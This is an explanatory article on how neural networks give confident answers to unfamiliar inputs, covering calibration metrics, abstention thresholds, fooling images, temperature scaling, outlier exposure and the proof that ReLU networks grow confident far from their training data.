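# Confident answers on unfamiliar inputs, and when to defer to an AI system

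## What confidence, calibration and abstention mean

Neural networks learn from examples, but they return an answer to almost any input, including inputs unlike any of those examples, which researchers call out-of-distribution. The answer to such an input may be wrong and still come with as much confidence as a correct one. The system should therefore decline some questions, and the person using it has to decide how much to trust its confidence.

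In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without providing the images. Across 20 subject categories, the models described details of the missing images, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. The team also asked Gemini-3-Pro, 200 times for each type of image, to diagnose a patient from a scan, slide, heart trace or skin photograph that did not exist. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the common answers, but diseases together outnumbered them and included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload would receive text that looks just like a reading of a real photograph.

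Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, attribute this fault to training data that contain no absent or mismatched images, so training never rewards or penalises any response to one. They suppose that the model then answers as though the most likely image for the question were present. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, so for a medical question the most likely image shows a disease. Experiments support the first half of this account. The fault shrank sharply when the team added blank and wrong images to training, with declining as the correct response. The idea that the model fills in a likely image is more speculative.

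### How an input can be unfamiliar

A training distribution is the statistical pattern behind the training examples: which inputs occur, how often, and which answers go with them. Most models are built on the assumption that later inputs will come from the same distribution, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes as a closed-world assumption. Any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of later data is a distribution shift.

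The simplest kind of unfamiliar input is pure noise, such as a square of random pixels. Fooling images are related, but an algorithm constructs them deliberately to get a confident label. An input can also belong to a new category. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie, which it should reject because no food label is right. Finally, an input can show a familiar category in a new style, such as a pencil sketch of a pizza. A good classifier should still label the sketch correctly.

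For inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, a change of style alters $P(X)$ but leaves the set of labels alone (covariate shift), while a new category also alters $P(Y)$ (semantic shift). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, test the two separately because common benchmarks mix them. They also note a tension between classifying inputs in a new style correctly and detecting that the style is new. A food classifier that rejected every sketch, for example, would detect the unfamiliar style but fail to identify the food in the sketches.

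Language models add two cases that have no close parallel in image labelling. In the first, the question is worded ordinarily and has an answer, but the model never learned it, as might happen with the birthplace of a minor local official. In the second, the question has no answer because it leaves out something necessary or rests on a false premise ("In which year did Switzerland win the football World Cup?"). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, recommend retrieval or further training where the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and abstention where the question itself is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty).

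The boundary of a language model's training distribution is unclear. Anyone can check whether a published set of labelled photographs has a category for selfies, but nobody outside the company can check a leading language model's training data in this way. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found an average score of about 40. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. California and the European Union have both passed laws that require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these laws leave critical parts of the process hidden. A summary would also rarely show whether a particular fact was in the data.

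Broad training covers a great deal, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) warns that performance can still fall abruptly on a different language or highly specialised jargon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the task, prompt style, tools and goals can change as well as the inputs, so a model can look robust on a benchmark resembling its training data and fail when it is used differently. Some researchers respond by running small experiments in which they fully control the data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used models trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then introduced typos at a chosen rate, so the typos were unfamiliar almost by design. With a commercial model, researchers usually infer that a question is unfamiliar from how someone wrote it.

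### Three measures of confidence

An image classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each category $k$ it knows. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest softmax probability usually serves as the classifier's confidence. Suppose a food classifier knows only pizza, salad and soup, and a picture scores 5, 2 and 1. Softmax gives pizza about 94%. The probabilities for the three foods must add up to 100%, even if the picture is a selfie, so none is left for "none of these". Softmax also uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 0, −3 and −4 give the same 94%. This discards the overall level of the scores, which is useful because Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce weaker internal features than familiar ones.

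At each step, a language model applies softmax over a vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Length alone lowers this product, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71. Both figures measure how likely that exact wording is, given the text before it. A true answer with five equally natural phrasings may therefore score lower than a false one with a single phrasing.

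The third measure is expressed confidence, which is the confidence conveyed in a model's words, such as "I am 80% sure", a hedge, or a flat assertion. It is normally all that a user sees. Softmax probabilities, token probabilities, and measures computed from a model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) are forms of internal confidence.

These measures can differ widely for the same answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that in tests of small open models, stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Stated confidence can exceed accuracy by that much only when a model is usually wrong (Gemma-3-4B, for example, answered about 16% correctly), so the figures do not carry over to stronger systems, though the direction of the difference is still informative.

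A model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated partly because it is generated text, and nothing forces it to match the probabilities behind the answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the models studied, one direction in the activations carried a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, while stated confidence lay along another direction nearly at right angles to the first (cosine similarity below 0.04).

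A model's apparent confidence also depends on how it is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers and stated probabilities from five open models on four question sets. They held both fixed and measured each answer's token probability, varying only the text placed before the answer. The mean token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether token probability or stated probability was better calibrated. So a report that a model "was confident" means little unless it names the measure and the prompt.

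### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of the answers:

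$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

A model can easily have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without its confidence scores being useful. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its scores to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

That model lacks discrimination, the tendency to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

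The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. If the true chance of being correct is $p$ and the system reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(q-1)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Honest reporting is therefore the best policy under this score. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, works the case of a true chance of 70%: reporting 70% costs 0.21 on average, and reporting either 90% or 50% costs 0.25.

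Four imaginary models show how a model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The last two get 45 of the first 50 right and 25 of the other 50.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on the first 50, 50% on the rest | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
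| 99% on the first 50, 80% on the rest | 0.195 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

The model in the bottom row is badly overconfident, but it ranks its answers exactly as well as the one above it. Someone with a record of its results could replace 99% with 90% and 80% with 50%, which would make the two models identical. Relabelling could not improve how the model that gives 70% to everything ranks its answers. More generally, Li and Steyvers (2025) write in *Beyond Accuracy* that calibration can often be repaired after training, while better discrimination typically requires changing the training or the design.

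Researchers disagree about which property should take priority. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the actual confidence values. Li and Steyvers argue that a less accurate system with better discrimination can help a person more than a more accurate one with worse discrimination. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because anyone who compares a confidence figure with a fixed threshold needs the figure to mean what it appears to mean and to vary between good answers and bad ones.

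Calibration is also a property of a collection of answers, so it can hold for one collection and fail for another. A good score on familiar questions is weak evidence of calibration on unfamiliar ones, and often even that evidence is missing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

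### Abstention and the threshold for answering

Abstention means declining to answer, whether by writing "I don't know" or by asking for missing information. Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system receives 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 6 of those wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 6/60, or 10%.

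This system gives six wrong answers per 100 questions, but a user who has received an answer faces a 10% chance that it is wrong, because the system doesn't answer every question. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, caution that some statistical guarantees bound the error rate over all questions, not the rate over answered questions. Neither coverage nor selective risk is enough alone, since a system that answers only one easy question in a thousand can have a selective risk of zero.

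How sure should a system be before it answers? That depends on what an error costs. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-L$. If the probability of being correct is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

Answering beats abstaining when this exceeds zero. Rearranging gives $p(1+L) > L$, or

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With $L = 3$ the confidence threshold is 75%. At $p = 0.8$ an answer gains 0.2 on average, and at $p = 0.7$ it loses 0.2. With $L = 9$ the threshold is 90%. With $L = 0$ it is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Most benchmarks work this way, since they give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score.

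This is Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper. The original form assigns a loss of 1 to an error and $c$ to a rejection. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for any number of categories, which is to reject when the highest class probability is at most $1-c$. Setting $c = 1/(1+L)$ gives the threshold above. Terven and colleagues score a correct answer $1-\tau$, an error $-\tau$ and an abstention 0, which makes the threshold $\tau$. Training methods can use the same scoring as a reward. Applying the rule doesn't require the exact value of $p$, only whether it is above the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the threshold is 80%, so probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

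The derivation assumes that abstaining has no penalty, but it often does. If abstaining has a penalty of $a$, because a patient waits or a colleague has to take over, the threshold drops to $(L-a)/(1+L)$; with $L = 3$ and $a = 1$ it is 50%. These penalties depend on the situation, not the model, so two people can rightly require different levels of confidence before deferring to the same answer.

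A harder problem is that $p$ is the real probability of being correct, and a system has only its confidence to use in its place. With $L = 3$ and a threshold of 75%, the first of the four models in the table gives 90% to everything, so it answers all 100 questions and scores 70 − 90 = −20. The second gives 70% to everything, so it never answers and scores 0. The third answers only its first 50 questions and scores 45 − 15 = 30. The fourth has the same discrimination as the third, but both its confidence levels are above the threshold, so it answers everything and scores −20. Relabelling its confidence levels would raise its score to 30, but that requires a record of right and wrong answers on inputs of the same kind, which is likely to be missing when the input is unfamiliar.

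## Experiments with image classifiers: noise, fooling images and shifted data

An experimenter testing an image classifier knows its training set and can choose inputs outside it. If the input is noise or belongs to a new category, any confident label counts as a mistake. If it shows a familiar category in a new style, the experimenter can check whether confidence falls along with accuracy. Most of these experiments date from 2015 to 2023 and used networks far smaller than current ones.

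This section refers repeatedly to a few public collections of labelled pictures. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the usual version of ImageNet has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network would label with high confidence. Most of the images they found were unrecognisable, although they had hoped for recognisable ones. They used two pretrained networks: AlexNet, which mislabelled 42.6% of ImageNet test photographs (close to the best result of a few years earlier), and LeNet, which mislabelled 0.94% of MNIST test digits.

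The search used an evolutionary algorithm that stored the image with the highest confidence so far in each category. At each step, it picked a stored image at random, altered it at random and ran the result through the network. The new image replaced the stored one in every category where it scored higher.

The team represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel's values started as random noise and mutated independently, so the results looked like television static. In the indirect encoding, a small network built from functions such as sines and Gaussians computed each pixel's colour from its position. A single mutation could therefore change the whole picture, and the results tended to have symmetry and repeated patterns. This encoding can produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred some by picking the ones they liked.

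On MNIST, both encodings produced images that looked nothing like digits, yet the network's median confidence in them reached 99.99% within 200 generations. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet, where the direct encoding's images had a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although confidence reached at least 99% in 45 categories. The indirect encoding's images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and many exceeded 99.99%. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives the ImageNet network's median confidence on real test photographs as 60.3%, or 86.7% for those it labelled correctly.

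The team also tried replacing the random changes with gradient ascent, which calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a chosen category, then changes all the pixels to raise that probability. Starting from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise, this method also reached 99.99% probability with mostly unrecognisable images.

Many of the indirectly encoded images contained some fragment of their category. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of the animal. Some images repeated such a fragment many times, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the confidence slightly. This suggests that the network responded to local details and relied little on how they fitted together. Nguyen and colleagues offer a more general hypothesis. A classifier only has to divide the space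 of possible images between its categories, and the region it assigns to "baseball" may be far larger than the part that contains photographs of baseballs. An image deep inside that region can then get high confidence while resembling nothing in the training set.

Some fooling images also worked on networks that were not used in the search. Two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, though both were at least 99% confident for only 6.1%. On MNIST the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. AlexNet also gave the expected label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a network with a different design, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance among 1,000 categories. When the search used the average confidence of three different networks, it still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 categories.

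An obvious remedy is to train the network on fooling images. The team put indirectly encoded ones in a new category, trained a new network and repeated the search. On ImageNet, adding 9,000 of these images cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Retraining hardly helped on MNIST, where the search still reached a median of 99.15% after 15 rounds, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

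The team suspects that the evolved patterns are easy to distinguish from photographs but hard to distinguish from handwritten digits. The retrained ImageNet network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures as fooling images, so it had apparently learned the general look that the encoding produces. This makes the ImageNet success less reassuring, because the retraining test did not include images made by gradient ascent, which look different.

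### The maximum-softmax baseline

Searching for fooling images reveals little about how classifiers respond to unfamiliar inputs that nobody has optimised. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested classifiers on noise and on images from other datasets. Their MNIST classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random Gaussian noise and 92% on letters in printed typefaces.

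Even so, the largest softmax probability helped distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen test digit got higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, an AUROC of 0.90 (the earlier examples compared right answers with wrong ones). The AUROC for the printed letters was 0.85. A CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 72% confidence on photographs of scenes outside its categories, with an AUROC of 0.95.

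A score of 91% is absurd as a probability that the noise is a digit, but it is low for that classifier, which usually gives real digits even higher scores. One can therefore set a cut-off based on the scores of familiar inputs and reject anything below it. This is the maximum-softmax baseline, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as hard to beat as a general-purpose method. It works less well when unfamiliar inputs are similar to the training data. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's text experiments, a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper articles distinguished such articles from blog posts with an AUROC of only 0.61.

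### Temperature scaling under shift

Networks can be overconfident on familiar inputs too. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured an expected calibration error of 16.53% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, against 4.85% for a much older five-layer design. Their explanation is that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by raising the probabilities of those labels. Accuracy on new images may still improve a little during this stage. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's calibration got worse.

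More recent networks show the same pattern. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked calibration while training several models, including a Vision Transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches. Calibration error reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They used ordinary test images, so the result is evidence about overconfidence in general and doesn't show how these models respond to noise or new categories.

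Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by a single number $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Developers choose $T$ to fit labelled examples not used in training. For the food classifier with scores of 5, 2 and 1, setting $T = 2$ lowers the confidence in pizza from 94% to 74%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change. On the 110-layer network, adjusting this one number cut the calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

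However, a selfie with scores of 5, 2 and 1 would also go from 94% to 74%, although its chance of being a pizza is zero. Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used to choose $T$ come from the same distribution as later inputs, and that each picture has one correct label. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) tested the second assumption on data where many people had labelled each item. Temperature scaling fitted to single labels always did worse than scaling fitted to the spread of human answers. For images the difference in Brier score was tiny, at most 0.003, but for judgements about text it averaged 0.079.

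Shifted inputs cause more trouble. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They compared an unadjusted network, temperature scaling and several other methods, including an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives the median expected calibration error across the 80 distorted versions and the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

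| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still reduced the error on these images, but by a smaller share where the error was larger. On CIFAR-10, it removed about 61% of the error at the median and 38% at the 75th percentile. On a set of online advertising data, where the team replaced some categories with random ones, it did slightly worse than the unadjusted network, with a median error of 0.113 against 0.097.

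Ensembles performed best overall, probably because separately trained networks tend to give different answers on strange inputs, and averaging those answers lowers the confidence. They were still far from reliable. In a test on bacterial DNA, the team trained classifiers on 10 classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 others. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. Ensembles also give weaker protection against a deliberate search for inputs that fool them, because the search can target the average directly, as it did with Nguyen and colleagues' three networks.

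### Modelling the data, and training on outliers

A classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image, but does not need to estimate $p(x)$, the probability of the image. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a system that also modeled $p(x)$ might be harder to fool, because it could discount its label when the image was improbable. Models that could estimate $p(x)$ for complex images were not yet available.

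Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that using density models to detect unfamiliar images can fail badly. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which shows animals and vehicles, and then tested it on new CIFAR-10 pictures and on house numbers from SVHN. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a likelier image. The new CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values), so the unfamiliar house numbers scored as likelier by an average of about 3,300 bits per picture.

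Two other types of density model made the same error, but a model trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of rating CIFAR-10 pictures as more likely than house numbers.

For a simplified version of Glow, the team traced the effect to the means and variances of the two collections and to the curvature of the model's log density. A one-dimensional example shows how variance can produce it. Suppose the model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the log density at $x$ is a constant minus $x^2/2$. The training data have an average $x^2$ of 1, so their average log density is the constant minus 0.5. A different collection with the same mean but half the standard deviation has an average $x^2$ of 0.25, so its average log density is higher, at the constant minus 0.125. The house-number images are a roughly similar case, because their pixel values vary less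 than those of CIFAR-10.

Another approach is to give the classifier examples of unfamiliar data during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\bigl[-\log f_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\bigl[H(\mathcal{U}; f(x))\bigr]$$

The first term rewards a high probability $f_y(x)$ for the correct label. The second term, a cross-entropy $H$, is smallest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the categories (the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. For CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from a huge collection of small web pictures, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR. The team then tested the classifier on other kinds of unfamiliar image that were not used in training.

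With the maximum-softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, a cut-off high enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar images also rejected 34.9% of the familiar ones. Outlier exposure reduced this false-alarm rate to 9.5%, and on CIFAR-100 it reduced the rate from 62.7% to 38.5%. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, even a 9.5% rate can produce many more false alarms than correct detections. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are unfamiliar, the detector will catch nine or ten of them and raise about 94 false alarms.

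The results depended heavily on the choice of outliers. When the team used familiar pictures with added noise, the classifier learned to detect that noise but got no better at detecting anything else. Exposure to 30 outside categories worked better than exposure to 10, but going beyond 30 added little. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' results with MNIST, where every added image came from one kind of generator. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, however, because outlier exposure was tested on fixed collections of images, while the MNIST network was tested with a new search for fooling images after each round.

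Exposure also partly fixed a density model. The model's AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers rose from 0.158, far worse than guessing, to 0.758. At the threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers, it still rejected 86.9% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Evidence that predictions become more cautious

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a single constant answer. This challenges the general belief that networks are erratic on unfamiliar inputs. The constant answer is close to the best one a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that best answer is the share of each label in the training data, so with ten equally common categories it is 10% for each.

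The team tested eight datasets, mostly of images, with natural shifts (sketches in place of photographs, skin images from patients in another country) and artificial ones. To measure how far each test set had shifted, they trained a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the simple model could do this, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the constant.

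They also propose a mechanism. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. Features of unfamiliar images line up less well with those weights than features of familiar images do, and shrink from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output. The measurements support this, and the team proved a version of it for a simplified type of network.

This drift can make a system abstain if abstaining is the cautious answer. Kang and colleagues trained a model to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing one of ten labels without seeing the picture has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining is better. As the pictures became less familiar, the model abstained more often and got a higher reward than a standard classifier, which almost never abstained.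 The comparison somewhat favors the reward model, because the standard classifier had no confidence threshold. Kang and colleagues also tested a version with a threshold calibrated on the shifted pictures themselves, as an upper limit, and the reward model's results were closer to that version's than to the standard classifier's.

Newer network designs also look better calibrated than the 2017 results would suggest. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that recent image models were well calibrated even on shifted data, with Vision Transformers among the best. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) quotes their finding that the advantage remains after temperature scaling.

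Dogah cites work by Wiles and colleagues in which accuracy and calibration on shifted data both tended to improve with larger models and with more data for pretraining (the initial training on a large, general collection). But Minderer and colleagues found that model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the differences between model families, and they point to architecture as a major cause. Because families differ in several ways at once, it's hard to say how much each difference contributes.

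Large-scale pretraining does not guarantee that a model's confidence is reliable. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions and can sort images into categories it was never specifically trained to recognise. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that LeVine and colleagues found CLIP to be miscalibrated when used this way. The leading models of late 2025 also described images that were not there.

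### Why both sets of results can be true

A search looks for the most confident answer among all possible images, while Kang and colleagues averaged confidence over collections of unoptimised images. Average confidence can fall even if some images get 99.99% confidence. A proof also shows that some common networks must give high-confidence answers far from the training data.

Kang and colleagues report exceptions that help explain the difference. When they altered MNIST digits to cause errors, the features grew larger and predictions moved away from the cautious constant. Something similar happened when they added speckled noise, which was not chosen to cause errors, to photographs of faces. A network trained to estimate age predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So distance from the training data isn't all that matters,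 because an unfamiliar input can still produce a strong response if it contains something the network uses as a cue, like the red stitching on the "baseball".

A classifier can also become more cautious on unfamiliar inputs and still be too confident. Suppose an unfamiliar picture halves the food classifier's scores of 5, 2 and 1. Its confidence falls from 94% to 74%, which is a large drop but still far too high for a selfie. The scores would have to shrink to a tenth of their original size to bring its confidence down to about 41%, near the 33% of a blind guess. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results for noise images fit this pattern, with confidence lower than for real digits but still averaging 91%.

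Fooling images show that a confidence of 99.99% alone doesn't mean the input is familiar to the classifier. They matter most where someone has a reason to deceive the system, such as at a face-recognition gate. Images made to fool one network can also fool another, so an attacker may not need access to the exact network. Fooling images don't show how often confident errors will occur in ordinary use. Tests on fixed collections of images do measure a rate, but only for the distortions and unfamiliar pictures that the experimenters chose, and Ovadia and colleagues' results varied widely from one distortion to another.

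The results also don't carry over directly to systems that answer in words. The food classifier must pick from a fixed list of labels, but a vision-language model can write that the picture isn't food, or that no picture arrived. When it gives a confident description instead, a fixed list of labels can't be the cause.

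## What can be proved about confidence away from the training data

A proof covers every input that meets its assumptions, not just the inputs someone tried in an experiment. How much we can learn from it about a real system depends on how closely the system meets those assumptions.

### Why confidence rises far from the data

Many image classifiers consist of layers that multiply their inputs by weights, add constants, and apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a network's confidence gets arbitrarily close to 100% as an input moves farther away in almost any direction.

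The proof relies on each ReLU either passing its number through or returning zero. As long as the same ReLUs return zero, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A finite network has finitely many patterns of active and inactive ReLUs, which divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The same is true of networks with convolutions, residual connections and pooling.

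Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a ray from the origin. Once the ray leaves a convex region it cannot come back, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that last region, the score for category $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The constants $a_k$ matter less and less as $\alpha$ grows. The category $k^*$ with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ wins, and its lead over every other category grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Its softmax probability is

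$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*} e^{\alpha\langle v_l - v_{k^*},\,x\rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

and every exponent in the sum tends to minus infinity, so the probability tends to 1.

Suppose a classifier with two categories gives them scores of $2a$ and $a$ at distance $a$ along some ray. Its confidence in the first category is $1/(1+e^{-a})$, which is 0.73 at $a = 1$, 0.993 at $a = 5$ and 0.99995 at $a = 10$. The confidence rises only because the input gets larger, although the input contains no better evidence for that category.

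The theorem's one condition is that no two categories have identical weights $v_k$ within a region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it. The word "almost" allows for directions in which two categories tie exactly for the largest slope, which make up a zero share of all directions.

Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the scores by a constant only makes confidence rise more slowly. With $T = 2$, the classifier in the example reaches 0.993 at $a = 10$ instead of $a = 5$. Abstaining below a confidence threshold fails too, since confidence on these inputs eventually exceeds any threshold below 1.

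### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't give the distance along a ray at which confidence becomes high. This is a serious gap for images, because pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a ray soon leaves the set of possible pictures. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN house numbers. They then moved the scaled images back into the valid range, and the classifiers were still over 95% confident in at least 98.7% of them. The same construction therefore produced confident errors on valid images, but this is an experimental result that the proof doesn't guarantee.

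The theorem also covers only some designs. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network, stop later layers from receiving ever larger values. They suggest this partly explains why Kang and colleagues saw predictions drift towards a cautious constant. The two results are compatible in any case, because Kang and colleagues used pictures with ordinary pixel values and the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size. Transformers, the design behind current language models, rely on normalisation and usually replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU. A smooth function alone does not keep outputs bounded. Rocha and colleagues trained a small GELU network without normalisation to compute $x^2$, and far from the data its output grew without limit in both directions.

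High confidence far away is a property of these networks and not of classification in general. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for radial basis function networks, an older design in which each score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$$

Far from every training example $x_l$, all the bumps are close to zero. The scores are then nearly equal, so a food classifier of this kind would give pizza, salad and soup about 33% each. Hein and colleagues describe a similar guarantee for neural networks as a very important open problem.

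### Training against confident noise

Since the theorem rules out a fix that only adjusts the scores, Hein and colleagues changed the training. In the simpler of their two methods, they filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalized the network for confidence on them. This resembles outlier exposure, but with generated noise instead of web pictures. To make the noise, they shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixels at random, then blurred the result to give it some larger structure.

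The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), penalises the most confident image in a neighbourhood of each noise image. Its loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Bigl[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\Bigr]$$

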